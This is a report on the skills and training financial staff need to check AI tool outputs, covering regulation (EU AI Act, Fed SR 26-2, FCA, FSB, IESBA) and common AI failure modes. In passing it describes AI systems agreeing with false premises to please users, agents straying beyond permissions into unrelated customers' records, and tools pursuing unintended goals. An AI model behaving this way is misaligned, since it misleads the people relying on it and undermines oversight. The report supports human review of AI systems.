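# The training and expertise financial staff need to check the output of AI tools

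## What does checking an AI tool's output involve?

Banks, insurers, investment firms and accountants use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applications, summarise documents, draft reports and sort through suspicious payments. In many of these uses, a member of staff (the reviewer) checks the output before the firm acts on it, and may accept, correct or reject it. Financial staff checked each other's work long before AI, and lenders routinely have a second person review a credit file. But AI tools can write a fluent page about a company in seconds, and their mistakes may differ from those a person would make.

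*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level. Retail firms have mostly kept a person closely involved in the work so far, but Mills expects many to give the tools much more freedom by 2030.

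Outsiders easily confuse the reviewer, who checks individual outputs, with the validator, who tests the tool itself. For a loan-scoring model, the validator compares a large number of past scores with what the borrowers went on to do, and decides in advance how much error the firm will tolerate. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example from a bank's trading business. The bank postponed a machine-learning model after testing showed that it did not consistently beat the older model and that its training data was unrepresentative of the data it would meet in use. Checking outputs one at a time would not have revealed these problems. The FSB wants validators to be independent of the developers and skilled enough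 for "effective challenge", the bank supervisors' term for critical review of a model by informed people who can bring about change.

A senior manager is accountable for whether the firm should use the tool, who reviews its output, and what happens when something goes wrong. In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime gives that responsibility a legal basis, and Mills believes the regime still applies however much a firm automates.

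The everyday reviewer has a narrower job than the validator and does it far more often. A credit analyst has one memo to approve, and an investigator has a queue of alerts to review. A validator's good results do not show that a particular memo is right. Mills similarly distinguishes strong general performance from reliability in the cases that matter most to customers.

### Three kinds of tool

A predictive model learns from past data and returns a number or a category. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and some banks let them approve or decline requests for credit cards and car loans. The FSB describes a regional bank whose model raises an alert when a small business shows early signs of cashflow trouble. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty repaying. However, the FSB doesn't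 report how many healthy borrowers the model also flagged, and a model that flagged everybody would catch 100% of the bad loans. The bank also reports that over 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default. Some presumably avoided it because the bank stepped in early, and others may never have been in danger. A staff member who receives an alert has to judge whether the borrower is really at risk, months before anybody knows the outcome.

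A language model produces text in reply to an instruction. One medium-sized bank in the FSB's draft uses one to extract financial data from a small company's documents and write a draft credit memo, the document on which an approver bases a lending decision. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The tool extracted the data with "over 80%" accuracy, which could leave many errors for the approver to find, depending on how the bank measured accuracy. The prose is harder to judge than the data, because two competent analysts would write different memos about the same borrower and both could be acceptable. The FSB observes that generative tools have a range of acceptable outputs and often no single correct one, so assessing them takes more human judgement.

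An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and can act through other software. For example, a bank's monitoring system might flag an account that received nine transfers in one morning and was empty by the afternoon. An agent could then open the account history, look up the senders, search for earlier alerts, write up its findings and recommend that the bank either close the alert or report the customer. The FSB warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them, and whoever assesses it has to check whether the steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. Searching the records of unrelated customers would be wrong even if the agent reached the right conclusion about this one.

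Agents' actions and capabilities can also shift over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts," according to the FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026 and quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A reviewer's knowledge of an agent may therefore be out of date within months. It also helps to know whether the tool is an agent at all, because a fixed workflow calls for a different kind of check from a system that chooses its own route. Mills complains that vendors now call older rules-based workflows "agentic" even though they have little real autonomy.

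### Accurate and reasonable

A reviewer checks whether each output is accurate, meaning that it matches the facts and the sources, and reasonable, meaning that it makes sense given everything else the reviewer knows.

An output can pass either test and fail the other. In the example of the nine transfers, the agent's write-up might match the bank's records on every amount, date and sender, and then conclude that the customer was receiving wages. That conclusion is implausible because nine unrelated people do not normally pay one person's wages on the same morning. The opposite failure is a credit memo with a profit margin that is typical for the borrower's trade but appears nowhere in the borrower's accounts. Because the margin looks normal, the reviewer will only catch the error by opening the accounts.

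Checking accuracy takes access to the sources and some patience, while checking reasonableness takes knowledge that is not in the file. A reviewer working alone has to do both, but a financial institution described in the FSB's draft split the work roughly along these lines. It used a language model to retrieve and summarise documents, including prospectuses. Some employees compared the output with the underlying documents to look for hallucinations (confident statements that are false or made up), and subject-matter experts separately judged how well the model handled technical topics. After these tests, the institution kept the tool on condition that a human reviewed all of its output for accuracy before it circulated internally.

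The first question is harder to answer for predictions, because no document contains the right answer. The FSB defines accuracy as how close an output is to a target or to what eventually happens, and the outcome of a five-year loan may not be known for years. Until then, the loan officer can only check that the model had the right applicant, the right income and all the existing debts, and judge whether the output is reasonable. A high score for someone who missed their last three payments might still be correct, but the officer should find out why the score is high before relying on it.

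### Two kinds of knowledge

System knowledge is knowing what a particular AI tool can do, where it fails and how to spot its failures. Subject-matter competence is knowing the financial task well enough to judge an output without relying on the tool. A data scientist who knows that language models sometimes invent references will look up every reference in a credit memo, but may not notice that the memo proposes loan conditions the borrower cannot meet. A lender with thirty years' experience will notice those conditions immediately, but may not think to look up the references because colleagues rarely invent them.

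The lender's instincts about people can mislead in other ways. In its June draft the FSB suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to AI agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", but it dropped the idea from the final text. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems right for reviewers. An experienced manager knows where a junior analyst is likely to cut corners, and checks there. That knowledge is less useful for checking a system that may handle the hard part of a case well and then misread a simple instruction.

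A reviewer doesn't have to be able to build the tool. Some large financial groups in the FSB's draft run "bootcamps" to produce staff who combine expertise in their field with AI development skills. Other firms concentrate on general AI literacy and restrict staff to specified tools. A reviewer needs less than the bootcamps teach, but needs more specific training than the general courses provide, because the reviewer is checking one tool on one task.

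### Automation bias

A person can have both kinds of knowledge and still fail to use them, for example because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. In a footnote to its draft, the FSB describes this as being "overly trusting" of automated outputs "without critical thinking".

Agreeing with the tool does not prove that a reviewer has the bias. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it almost every time and a careless one every time, so their records will differ only when the tool is wrong. The FSB suggests that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification, which it calls rubber-stamping. This pattern is a sensible reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show whether staff read the recommendations.

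The FSB thinks several misconceptions weaken oversight, including the beliefs that AI tools nearly always produce correct output and that involving a human makes oversight effective. The second is more awkward for firms because it is often why they assigned a reviewer. As part of the remedy, the FSB suggests that firms measure and reward the quality of review decisions. Reviewers whose targets count only cleared cases have a strong incentive to trust the tool's output.

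### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, question, correct or stop an AI system. The FSB's draft describes two common forms. "Human-in-the-loop" means a human approves every decision the AI makes, which suits work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. "Human-on-the-loop" means a human steps in periodically or only when necessary. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries by itself and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated.

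Labels such as "human-in-the-loop" are less precise than they sound, because whether a person is in the loop depends on which decision one counts. One large bank in the draft uses an AI agent to look for new fraud patterns and propose rules for intercepting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it goes live, which the FSB describes as human-in-the-loop oversight. But the bank processes millions of payments a day, and no analyst approves how a rule treats each payment.

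Supervisors have also become wary of the phrase "human in the loop". Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Mills wants firms that say a person remains in the loop to also specify what that person is supposed to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how they record and escalate a challenge.

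### Five roles for the human

Mills offers a finer scale, which he credits to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a July 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The scale's five levels are named after what the human does. The examples in the table are Mills's illustrations of how risk and compliance work could change, and he does not present them as existing deployments.

| Role | Division of work | Example from Mills |
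|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's identity file |
| Collaborator | The human and the AI plan and act together | An investigator and the tool build a money-laundering case file, testing hypotheses as they go |
| Consultant | The AI recommends; the human decides or guides | The tool sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate; staff set the risk appetite |
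| Approver | The AI prepares an action; the human authorises it | The tool investigates and drafts a suspicious activity report; an analyst approves the filing |
| Observer | The AI acts within limits; the human monitors | The tool adapts its detection methods and pursues investigations; staff watch for deteriorating performance |

The operator has the simplest check. An analyst who asked for a summary of a file can compare the two, looking for omissions as well as errors. A collaborator's check is harder because the output is a joint product. Some of the assumptions in the case file are the investigator's own, and the tool may have built on them without testing them. The investigator should be able to trace each claim to a piece of evidence and should go back to any explanation dropped early in the work with the tool.

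Mills describes the consultant's role in one passage as the AI recommending and the human deciding, and in another as the AI leading and the human giving guidance. Someone who decides must examine the recommendation and the alternatives behind it, including the alerts that the tool ranked too low to escalate. Someone who only gives guidance may see only the questions the tool presents to them, which can leave the final decision unchecked. A firm that uses the term "consultant" should decide which role it means.

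An analyst who approves a suspicious activity report, which tells the authorities about a possible crime, reviews a finished draft. The analyst has to check the facts, whether they support the suspicion, and whether the agent stayed within its permissions while gathering them. If the agent can close alerts on its own, someone also has to sample the closed alerts separately, because the analyst sees only the cases the agent reports and can't find a wrongly closed alert by reviewing drafts, however carefully.

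The system has already acted by the time an observer looks. The observer checks logs, samples of completed cases, complaints and error rates, along with the limits the firm set beforehand. The observer looks for a change in the pattern, such as more alerts closed than last month or customer records opened for no clear reason, and needs the power to stop the system if one appears. Subject-matter competence still matters because somebody has to judge whether the sampled cases were handled correctly.

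Mills thinks firms are more likely to fully automate routine, reversible work and to keep human approval or review for work such as disputed transactions and complex complaints, so he does not expect every task to reach the end of the scale. CNA reports that, under the FSB's final guidance, firms should similarly set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Under such a rule, one investigator could be an observer for most of the day but become an approver, with a full file to read, each time a case meets a trigger.

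## What do laws and regulators require of the people who check?

Very few rules mention the person who checks an AI tool's output. Most of those that apply to reviewers were written about something else, such as lending models, stockbrokers' supervisors or the conduct of senior bankers. A firm can be fined for breaking a law or a binding regulatory rule, whereas supervisory guidance only describes what a regulator considers good practice. Some of the ideas most directly relevant to reviewers are still only proposals.

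### AI literacy in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers everybody who uses AI at work. It binds "providers", which develop AI systems and supply them or put them into use under their own name, and "deployers", which use them professionally. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is also a provider. The Act also applies to firms outside the EU if the tool's output is used inside it, so it covers a London insurer that prices French policies with AI.

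Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but lawmakers later weakened it. Firms originally had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". It also states that firms don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

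*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's markup of the old text with the new, shows that firms must still consider what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. A generic video about chatbots would therefore be a weak way to meet this requirement for a team that reviews loan decisions.

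Under the old wording, an authority could ask whether a particular credit analyst knew enough. The word "sufficient" implied a threshold, though the Act did not specify one. The new wording focuses on the measures the firm took, so a bank that ran a sensible course for its analysts would seem to comply even if one of them learned nothing from it.

The European Union justified the change by arguing that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of firm and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones. This argument is reasonable for a small business that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter but much less persuasive for a large bank, and the amendment relaxes the duty for both. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.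 Either the examples or the objectives could make the weaker duty more specific.

Even the old Article 4 did not fully cover the skills reviewers need, because the Act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way, along with awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An analyst could meet that definition and still be unable to tell that a credit memo's cashflow forecast is wrong.

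### Overseers of high-risk systems

The Act requires more for systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category expressly excludes tools used to detect financial fraud. A tool that drafts credit memos about small companies would usually fall outside it too, but a bank might well use the same tool for loan applications from sole traders, who are individuals.

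For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. This rule is much stronger than Article 4 because it concerns the person as well as the firm's efforts. If the loan officer overseeing a tool attends every course and still cannot judge its output, the bank has not met the requirement. Under a recital in the original Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, this competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". Lawmakers removed that threshold from Article 4, but it still partly applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

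Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which must allow people to oversee it effectively. It comes closer than the other rules to a job description for the reviewer. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer should be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
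- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

If a scoring tool is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country and have little credit history there, the provider should make that limitation clear, and the loan officer should recognise such an applicant and be free to reject the score. Most of the list concerns knowledge of the AI system, though. Only the word "competence" in Article 26(2) covers the officer's knowledge of lending, and the Act doesn't define it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and could define the term there.

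The high-risk rules for these uses do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national arrangements were behind schedule. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The postponement also widens an existing exemption. A high-risk system put into service before the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a scoring model in mid-2027 could therefore keep using it after December without Article 26(2) applying to the officers who review its scores. Because lenders have to update their models periodically, how long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change.

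Breaching Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large firms, the limit is the higher of the two. The Act's main list of fines doesn't include Article 4, so national law largely determines the penalties for neglecting AI literacy.

### US banks and effective challenge

American bank supervisors have relied on guidance. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter it developed with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The letter made effective challenge a guiding principle for managing models, and described it as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who could identify a model's limitations and produce changes.

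According to SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Competence meant technical knowledge and modelling skill. A competent challenger could still fail if the bank rewarded quick approval of models or if nobody senior listened, so the letter also covered pay, separation from the model's developers, and standing within the organisation.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Under the new guidance, effective challenge comes from "objective experts" who evaluate model risk and bring about changes throughout a model's life. They need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. Replacing "informed parties" with "experts" arguably raises the standard of competence. However, the new description omits incentives, although the guidance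 still mentions misaligned incentives as a possible conflict of interest. That is a pity, because someone whose bonus depends on clearing cases has a reason not to raise challenges.

Effective challenge is mostly a standard for validators. SR 26-2 gives everyday reviewers less guidance, but it says that using a model well depends on clearly understanding its limitations, and that users benefit from supplementing its output with other analysis. For example, a loan officer might compare a model's estimate of default risk with the borrower's recent bank statements.

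The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it.

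The largest gap for this report is in a footnote to SR 26-2, where the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that scores borrowers with a conventional machine-learning model has guidance on who should challenge the model, but if it uses a language model to write the credit memo, SR 26-2 leaves the choice of suitable controls to the bank's own risk management. This is odd, because a credit memo usually takes more human judgement to assess than a score does.

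The agencies knew the guidance left a gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments but imposes no duties, so any standard for the people who review these tools would have to come later. The OCC also withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

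### US brokers

US brokerage firms must follow Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule requires firms to supervise their staff and business, which includes making reasonable efforts to ensure that supervisors are qualified for their responsibilities by experience or training. It does not mention AI, but FINRA reminded firms in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

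FINRA's Rule 2210 generally requires a qualified principal to approve marketing material for retail investors before the firm uses it. A principal is a supervisor registered with FINRA, normally after passing an exam. If a language model drafts a brochure about a bond fund, the principal who approves it has therefore normally had to show some knowledge of securities rules, but the exam did not test whether they would notice that the model had invented the fund's past returns.

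FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, suggests that firms using generative AI consider monitoring prompts and outputs, having people review the outputs, and checking regularly for errors and bias. It also warns that general-purpose AI agents may lack the specialist knowledge that complex financial tasks require, which makes the reviewer's own knowledge more important. These suggestions create no new legal duties, but they give firms some idea of what FINRA's examiners might ask when they apply Rule 3110 to an AI tool.

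### The UK's accountable managers

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the FCA can take action against that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who put an untrained person in charge of reviewing AI-drafted complaint responses would struggle to defend that decision. But the regime addresses the reviewer's competence only indirectly, through the senior manager, and often only after something has gone wrong.

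The FCA has more direct rules on competence, though it wrote none of them specifically for AI. Its "competent employees rule" requires firms to employ people with the skills, knowledge and expertise their responsibilities require. Firms must also regularly assess whether certain staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their roles, including whether they are competent. For some retail work, such as advising on investments or mortgages, the training and competence rules also require staff to have qualifications, and firms must supervise them until they have demonstrated their competence.

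These rules already apply when the work changes. If a mortgage adviser used to write recommendations and now reviews ones written by a tool, the adviser needs the skills to review them. The rules don't specify those skills. The adviser's qualification is evidence of knowledge about mortgages, but it is little evidence that the adviser can find a mistake in a fluent and mostly accurate recommendation.

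Gerace (2026), in *UK financial firms might have to prove their AI oversight competency*, reported on 6 March that, according to a senior official, the FCA might require firms to demonstrate the competence of staff who oversee AI systems. Gerace noted that firms were already accountable for the results of using AI but had no clear standard for effective human oversight. This requirement would be a large change, because firms would need evidence of their reviewers' competence before a failure occurred.

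Four months later, Mills was more cautious in his review for the FCA's board. He wanted firms to explain what a person "in the loop" does, and thought the move towards supervising AI would require new skills. But he found the existing framework sound and warned against rushing to write rules. Respondents to his review wanted clarity about how the existing regime applies, and no firm argued for changing senior managers' accountability. His seven headline recommendations do not include a competence test for overseers, and the FCA's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

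Regulators may not need new rules to provide this clarity. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on the assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Guidance on assurance could help reviewers a lot, because a senior manager who knows what evidence the FCA expects is likely to ask their teams for it.

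### International guidance

The FSB cannot bind firms, and it describes its 12 sound practices as a menu. Two concern the people who check. Practice 4 covers an organisation's ability to learn and adapt, and Practice 10 covers human oversight.

Practice 4 of the June draft suggests basic AI training for all staff, so that they can recognise inappropriate use, automation errors, over-reliance and unusual model behaviour. It adds specialist training for developers, validators, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams, and separate training for the board. It also suggests that firms include lessons from incidents and near misses in their training, which seems especially useful for reviewers. They would probably learn more from a real memo in which the tool confused two companies with similar names than from a general warning about hallucinations.

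The list of specialists omits credit analysts and claims handlers. Practice 4 alone would give them only the same basic course as everyone else, even though they may check more AI output than anyone else in the firm. Practice 10 partly fills this gap with a suggestion that firms tailor training to the stage of the tool's life a person is responsible for, so someone who reviews outputs after launch would be trained for that job.

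The FSB defines meaningful oversight as having "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Under Practice 10, firms' tasks also include "assessing whether human overseers are providing effective oversight", a demand missing from most other texts. Training records alone would not satisfy it, because they record attendance and don't measure how well a person reviews.

For evidence, the draft suggests tracking when people override the tool and looking for patterns. It treats rubber-stamping as a warning sign, along with overrides that suggest the tool is pursuing the wrong goals. Overrides are hard to interpret without knowing which outputs were wrong. A reviewer who overrides a third of an agent's recommendations might be correctly catching a poor agent's errors, or might simply distrust machines.

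According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, the FSB's final guidance keeps its framework of 12 practices and still expects firms to adapt their capabilities and oversight as AI develops. The intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on the tool's autonomy, complexity and explainability. CNA reports that the final text now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. That makes the reviewer's competence more important, because more intensive review would achieve very little if the reviewer could not recognise an error.

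Securities regulators coordinate through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). In its 2021 guidance on AI, IOSCO asked regulators to require firms to have adequate skills, expertise and experience to develop, test, deploy and oversee the technology. It also said compliance and risk staff should be able to understand and challenge the algorithms. IOSCO published a toolkit on the subject in May 2026. Its publications do not bind firms directly, so any duty on a fund manager's reviewers has to come from a national regulator.

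### Accountants

Accountants have a professional code as well as their employer's rules. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that professional bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. Revisions that took effect in December 2024 require an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose.

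The code lists factors to consider, including how far the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has properly tested the technology for that purpose, whether the inputs are appropriate, and what controls the organisation has over its use. Another factor is whether the accountant can understand, use and explain the technology, or has access to an expert who can. Two people may therefore hold the necessary knowledge between them. For example, an auditor might judge whether a list of unusual transactions makes sense for the client's business, while a colleague explains how the tool selected them.

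It also names automation bias as a threat to professional judgement. Its most important difference from the banking texts is that it places the duty on the individual. An accountant whose employer provides no training still has to decide whether the output is fit to use, and relying on it without the competence to judge it could be an ethical breach.

### Competence without a pass mark

| Text | Whom it addresses | Status | Standard for the individual |
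|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Firms that provide or use AI in the EU | Law, weakened in July 2026 | No specific level |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Firms that use high-risk systems | Law, applies from December 2027 | Necessary competence, training and authority |
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI | Appropriate expertise, for those who challenge models |
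| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms | Binding rule | Supervisors qualified by experience or training |
| FCA competent employees rule | UK financial firms | Binding rule | Skills, knowledge and expertise for the role |
| Practices 4 and 10, FSB | Financial institutions worldwide | Guidance | Ability, authority and incentive to intervene |
| IESBA code | Individual accountants | Professional code, where adopted | Ability to judge whether using the output is appropriate |

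Several of these texts treat knowledge as only part of what a reviewer needs. The AI Act calls for both competence and authority, the American guidance calls for both expertise and standing, and the FSB adds incentive. A junior analyst who sees that a memo is wrong but cannot stop it from going out would fall short of all three. Most of the texts also put the duty on the firm, which chooses the reviewers and decides what training they get.

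None of these texts specifies how good a reviewer has to be. They set no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, no required number of training hours and no test of whether someone can find errors in an AI tool's output. They also don't specify how soon a reviewer needs retraining after a tool changes, or how a firm should weigh thirty years' experience in lending against a thorough knowledge of language models.

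Regulators set exams for brokers, investment advisers and others in finance, but there are decent reasons not to set a pass mark for checking AI output. Missing one error in twenty might be tolerable in summaries of news articles and disastrous in payment approvals, and an exam about a particular tool could soon be out of date. A firm is better placed to set the standard for its own tools and tasks. It does need to set one, though, because it can comply with the new Article 4 by running a course, without ever finding out whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

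## What must a reviewer know about how AI tools fail?

A firm that sets its own standard for reviewers has to decide how much they should know about AI tools. They need at least a rough idea of how a tool produces its output, so that they know where to look for mistakes.

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, given the instruction and everything written so far, and picks one. It learned those likelihoods from an enormous amount of text. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a database.

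### Invented facts and references

An AI model that has learned what references look like can pair a real author with a plausible title that the author never wrote. In a credit memo, it might cite a market report that no research firm ever published. False references look just like real ones, so the reviewer can catch them only by looking up every reference.

AI tools can invent sources and quotations, as apparently happened in a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department hired the firm in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never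 heard of, apparently well outside her field. According to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he thought at once that the book was almost certainly a hallucination. He went on to find up to 20 errors, including references to research papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judge. He considered the quotation more serious than the book because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

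Rudge alerted the media. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* show that officials passed a journalist's questions to Deloitte in August 2025. The department published a corrected version of the report online in early October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. The new version also included a disclosure that Deloitte had used a language model, which Panchutantra (2025), in *Deloitte's AI fiasco*, identifies as GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, which CFO Dive puts at over A$97,000. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

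Rudge spotted the nonexistent book quickly because he knew the professor's work. But somebody who knew no welfare law could have found the same error by searching a library catalogue.

Disclosing the use of AI does not replace this check. Deloitte stated in a later report, on merging universities in Western Australia, that it had used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but that report also contained invented references. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, the report listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million and gave their total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. The article does not establish whether a person or a tool made the mistake, but anyone who added the two numbers would have caught it. The state then suspended Deloitte from most of its government contracts for three months, according to Head Topics'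 *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

### Wrong columns, periods, units and signs

An annual report usually prints this year's figures beside last year's. Software often converts such a table into plain text before the model processes it, which can separate a number from its heading. The model may then copy a number from the wrong column. These errors are harder to spot than invented numbers because the copied number does appear in the document. To check a figure, a reviewer should find it in the source and read the row label, the column heading, the date and the unit.

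A tool can also choose the wrong kind of number. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on building 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. One task was to find how much cash had moved in connection with a company's share capital. The answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the total balance of that capital, 933.6 million.

Unit errors occur because a company may state "in thousands" only once, at the top of a page. Sign errors occur because some documents show costs as negative numbers and others show them as positive numbers to subtract. One agent in the same tests recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. This kind of error changes the cash balance by twice the amount, so if a firm pays $50,000 in tax and the tool records it as a receipt, the balance will be $100,000 too high. Comparing the balance with the bank statement reveals the gap, and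 a gap of exactly twice a known payment suggests a wrong sign.

### Omissions

A model can stop searching once it has enough material for a plausible answer. Everything in that answer may be true, so a reader can't see what the model missed.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 configurations of AI models on questions about complete workbooks. One task was to list every tenancy with a rent discount about to end or a break clause that could still be used. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but missed three others. Those three were on a separate sheet of break clauses, where a filter hid one of them. Somebody valuing the building from this answer could miss that three tenants might leave.

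A reviewer who starts with the answer and checks each item against the file would approve all six. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start with the file and count what belongs in the answer. The reviewer also has to start with the file when a tool reports that information is missing. In another task from this benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), GPT-6 Astra stated that a workbook did not identify who was handling a pending product certification, but another sheet in the workbook did.

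### Outdated, inconsistent and overly agreeable answers

A model's built-in knowledge stops at about the time its developer finished collecting the training text. A model trained on text up to 2025 may describe SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's old guidance on model risk, as current. For anything that changes, such as a rule, an interest rate or a company's name, the reviewer should look up the current version and its date.

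Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks and ran each task eight times. No model produced a fully correct answer in all eight runs on more than 2.6% of the tasks, although one model produced a fully correct answer in at least one run on 21.5%. Running an important question again is an easy check. If two runs give different figures for last year's revenue, at least one is wrong. Matching figures are much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since the seven agents all reported the same wrong figure of 933.6 million.

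A model may also accept a false premise. If an analyst asks why a borrower's profit margin fell when it actually rose, the model may give plausible reasons for the fall. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In GDP.xlsx, 14 of the 70 tasks contained either a wrong figure or a question that the model could not fully answer from the file, and the model had to point this out. A reviewer should see the question as well as the answer, check any fact the question assumes, and ask again in neutral terms, such as "What happened to the margin?"

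### What document search fixes and what it breaks

Many firms connect their language model to a search of selected documents. The software finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the instruction, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It reduces made-up content because the model has real text to work from, and it helps with outdated knowledge if the firm keeps the documents current. It also gives the reviewer a source to check the answer against.

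When an AI tool searches for documents, it can return a passage from the wrong one, such as last year's lending policy or the accounts of a company with a similar name. It can also miss the one document needed to answer the question. A reviewer should check the source's date and the company it describes, and consider which documents the search should have found.

A cited source may be real and not support the claim. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) describes a KPMG study that cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company used AI agents. The press release did not mention AI. A reviewer would have caught this error by reading the press release, but not by only confirming that it existed.

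A source can itself also be wrong. EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty schemes after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined its 27 references. One cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. According to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*, the same invented reference had appeared word for word in a financial technology blog six months earlier. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anybody can check whether a report exists. According to Infobae, GPTZero also tested three chatbots and found that all three repeated false information from a PwC document. A reviewer who finds a surprising statistic in a respectable report should trace it to whoever first collected the data.

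### Predictive models

A predictive model relies on new cases behaving like the cases it learned from. Its loss of accuracy when conditions change is called drift. Suppose a lender trained a model on loans from years when interest rates were close to zero. Borrowers with large variable-rate debts rarely missed payments then, so the model learned to treat such debts as harmless. When rates rise, it will keep giving these borrowers good scores.

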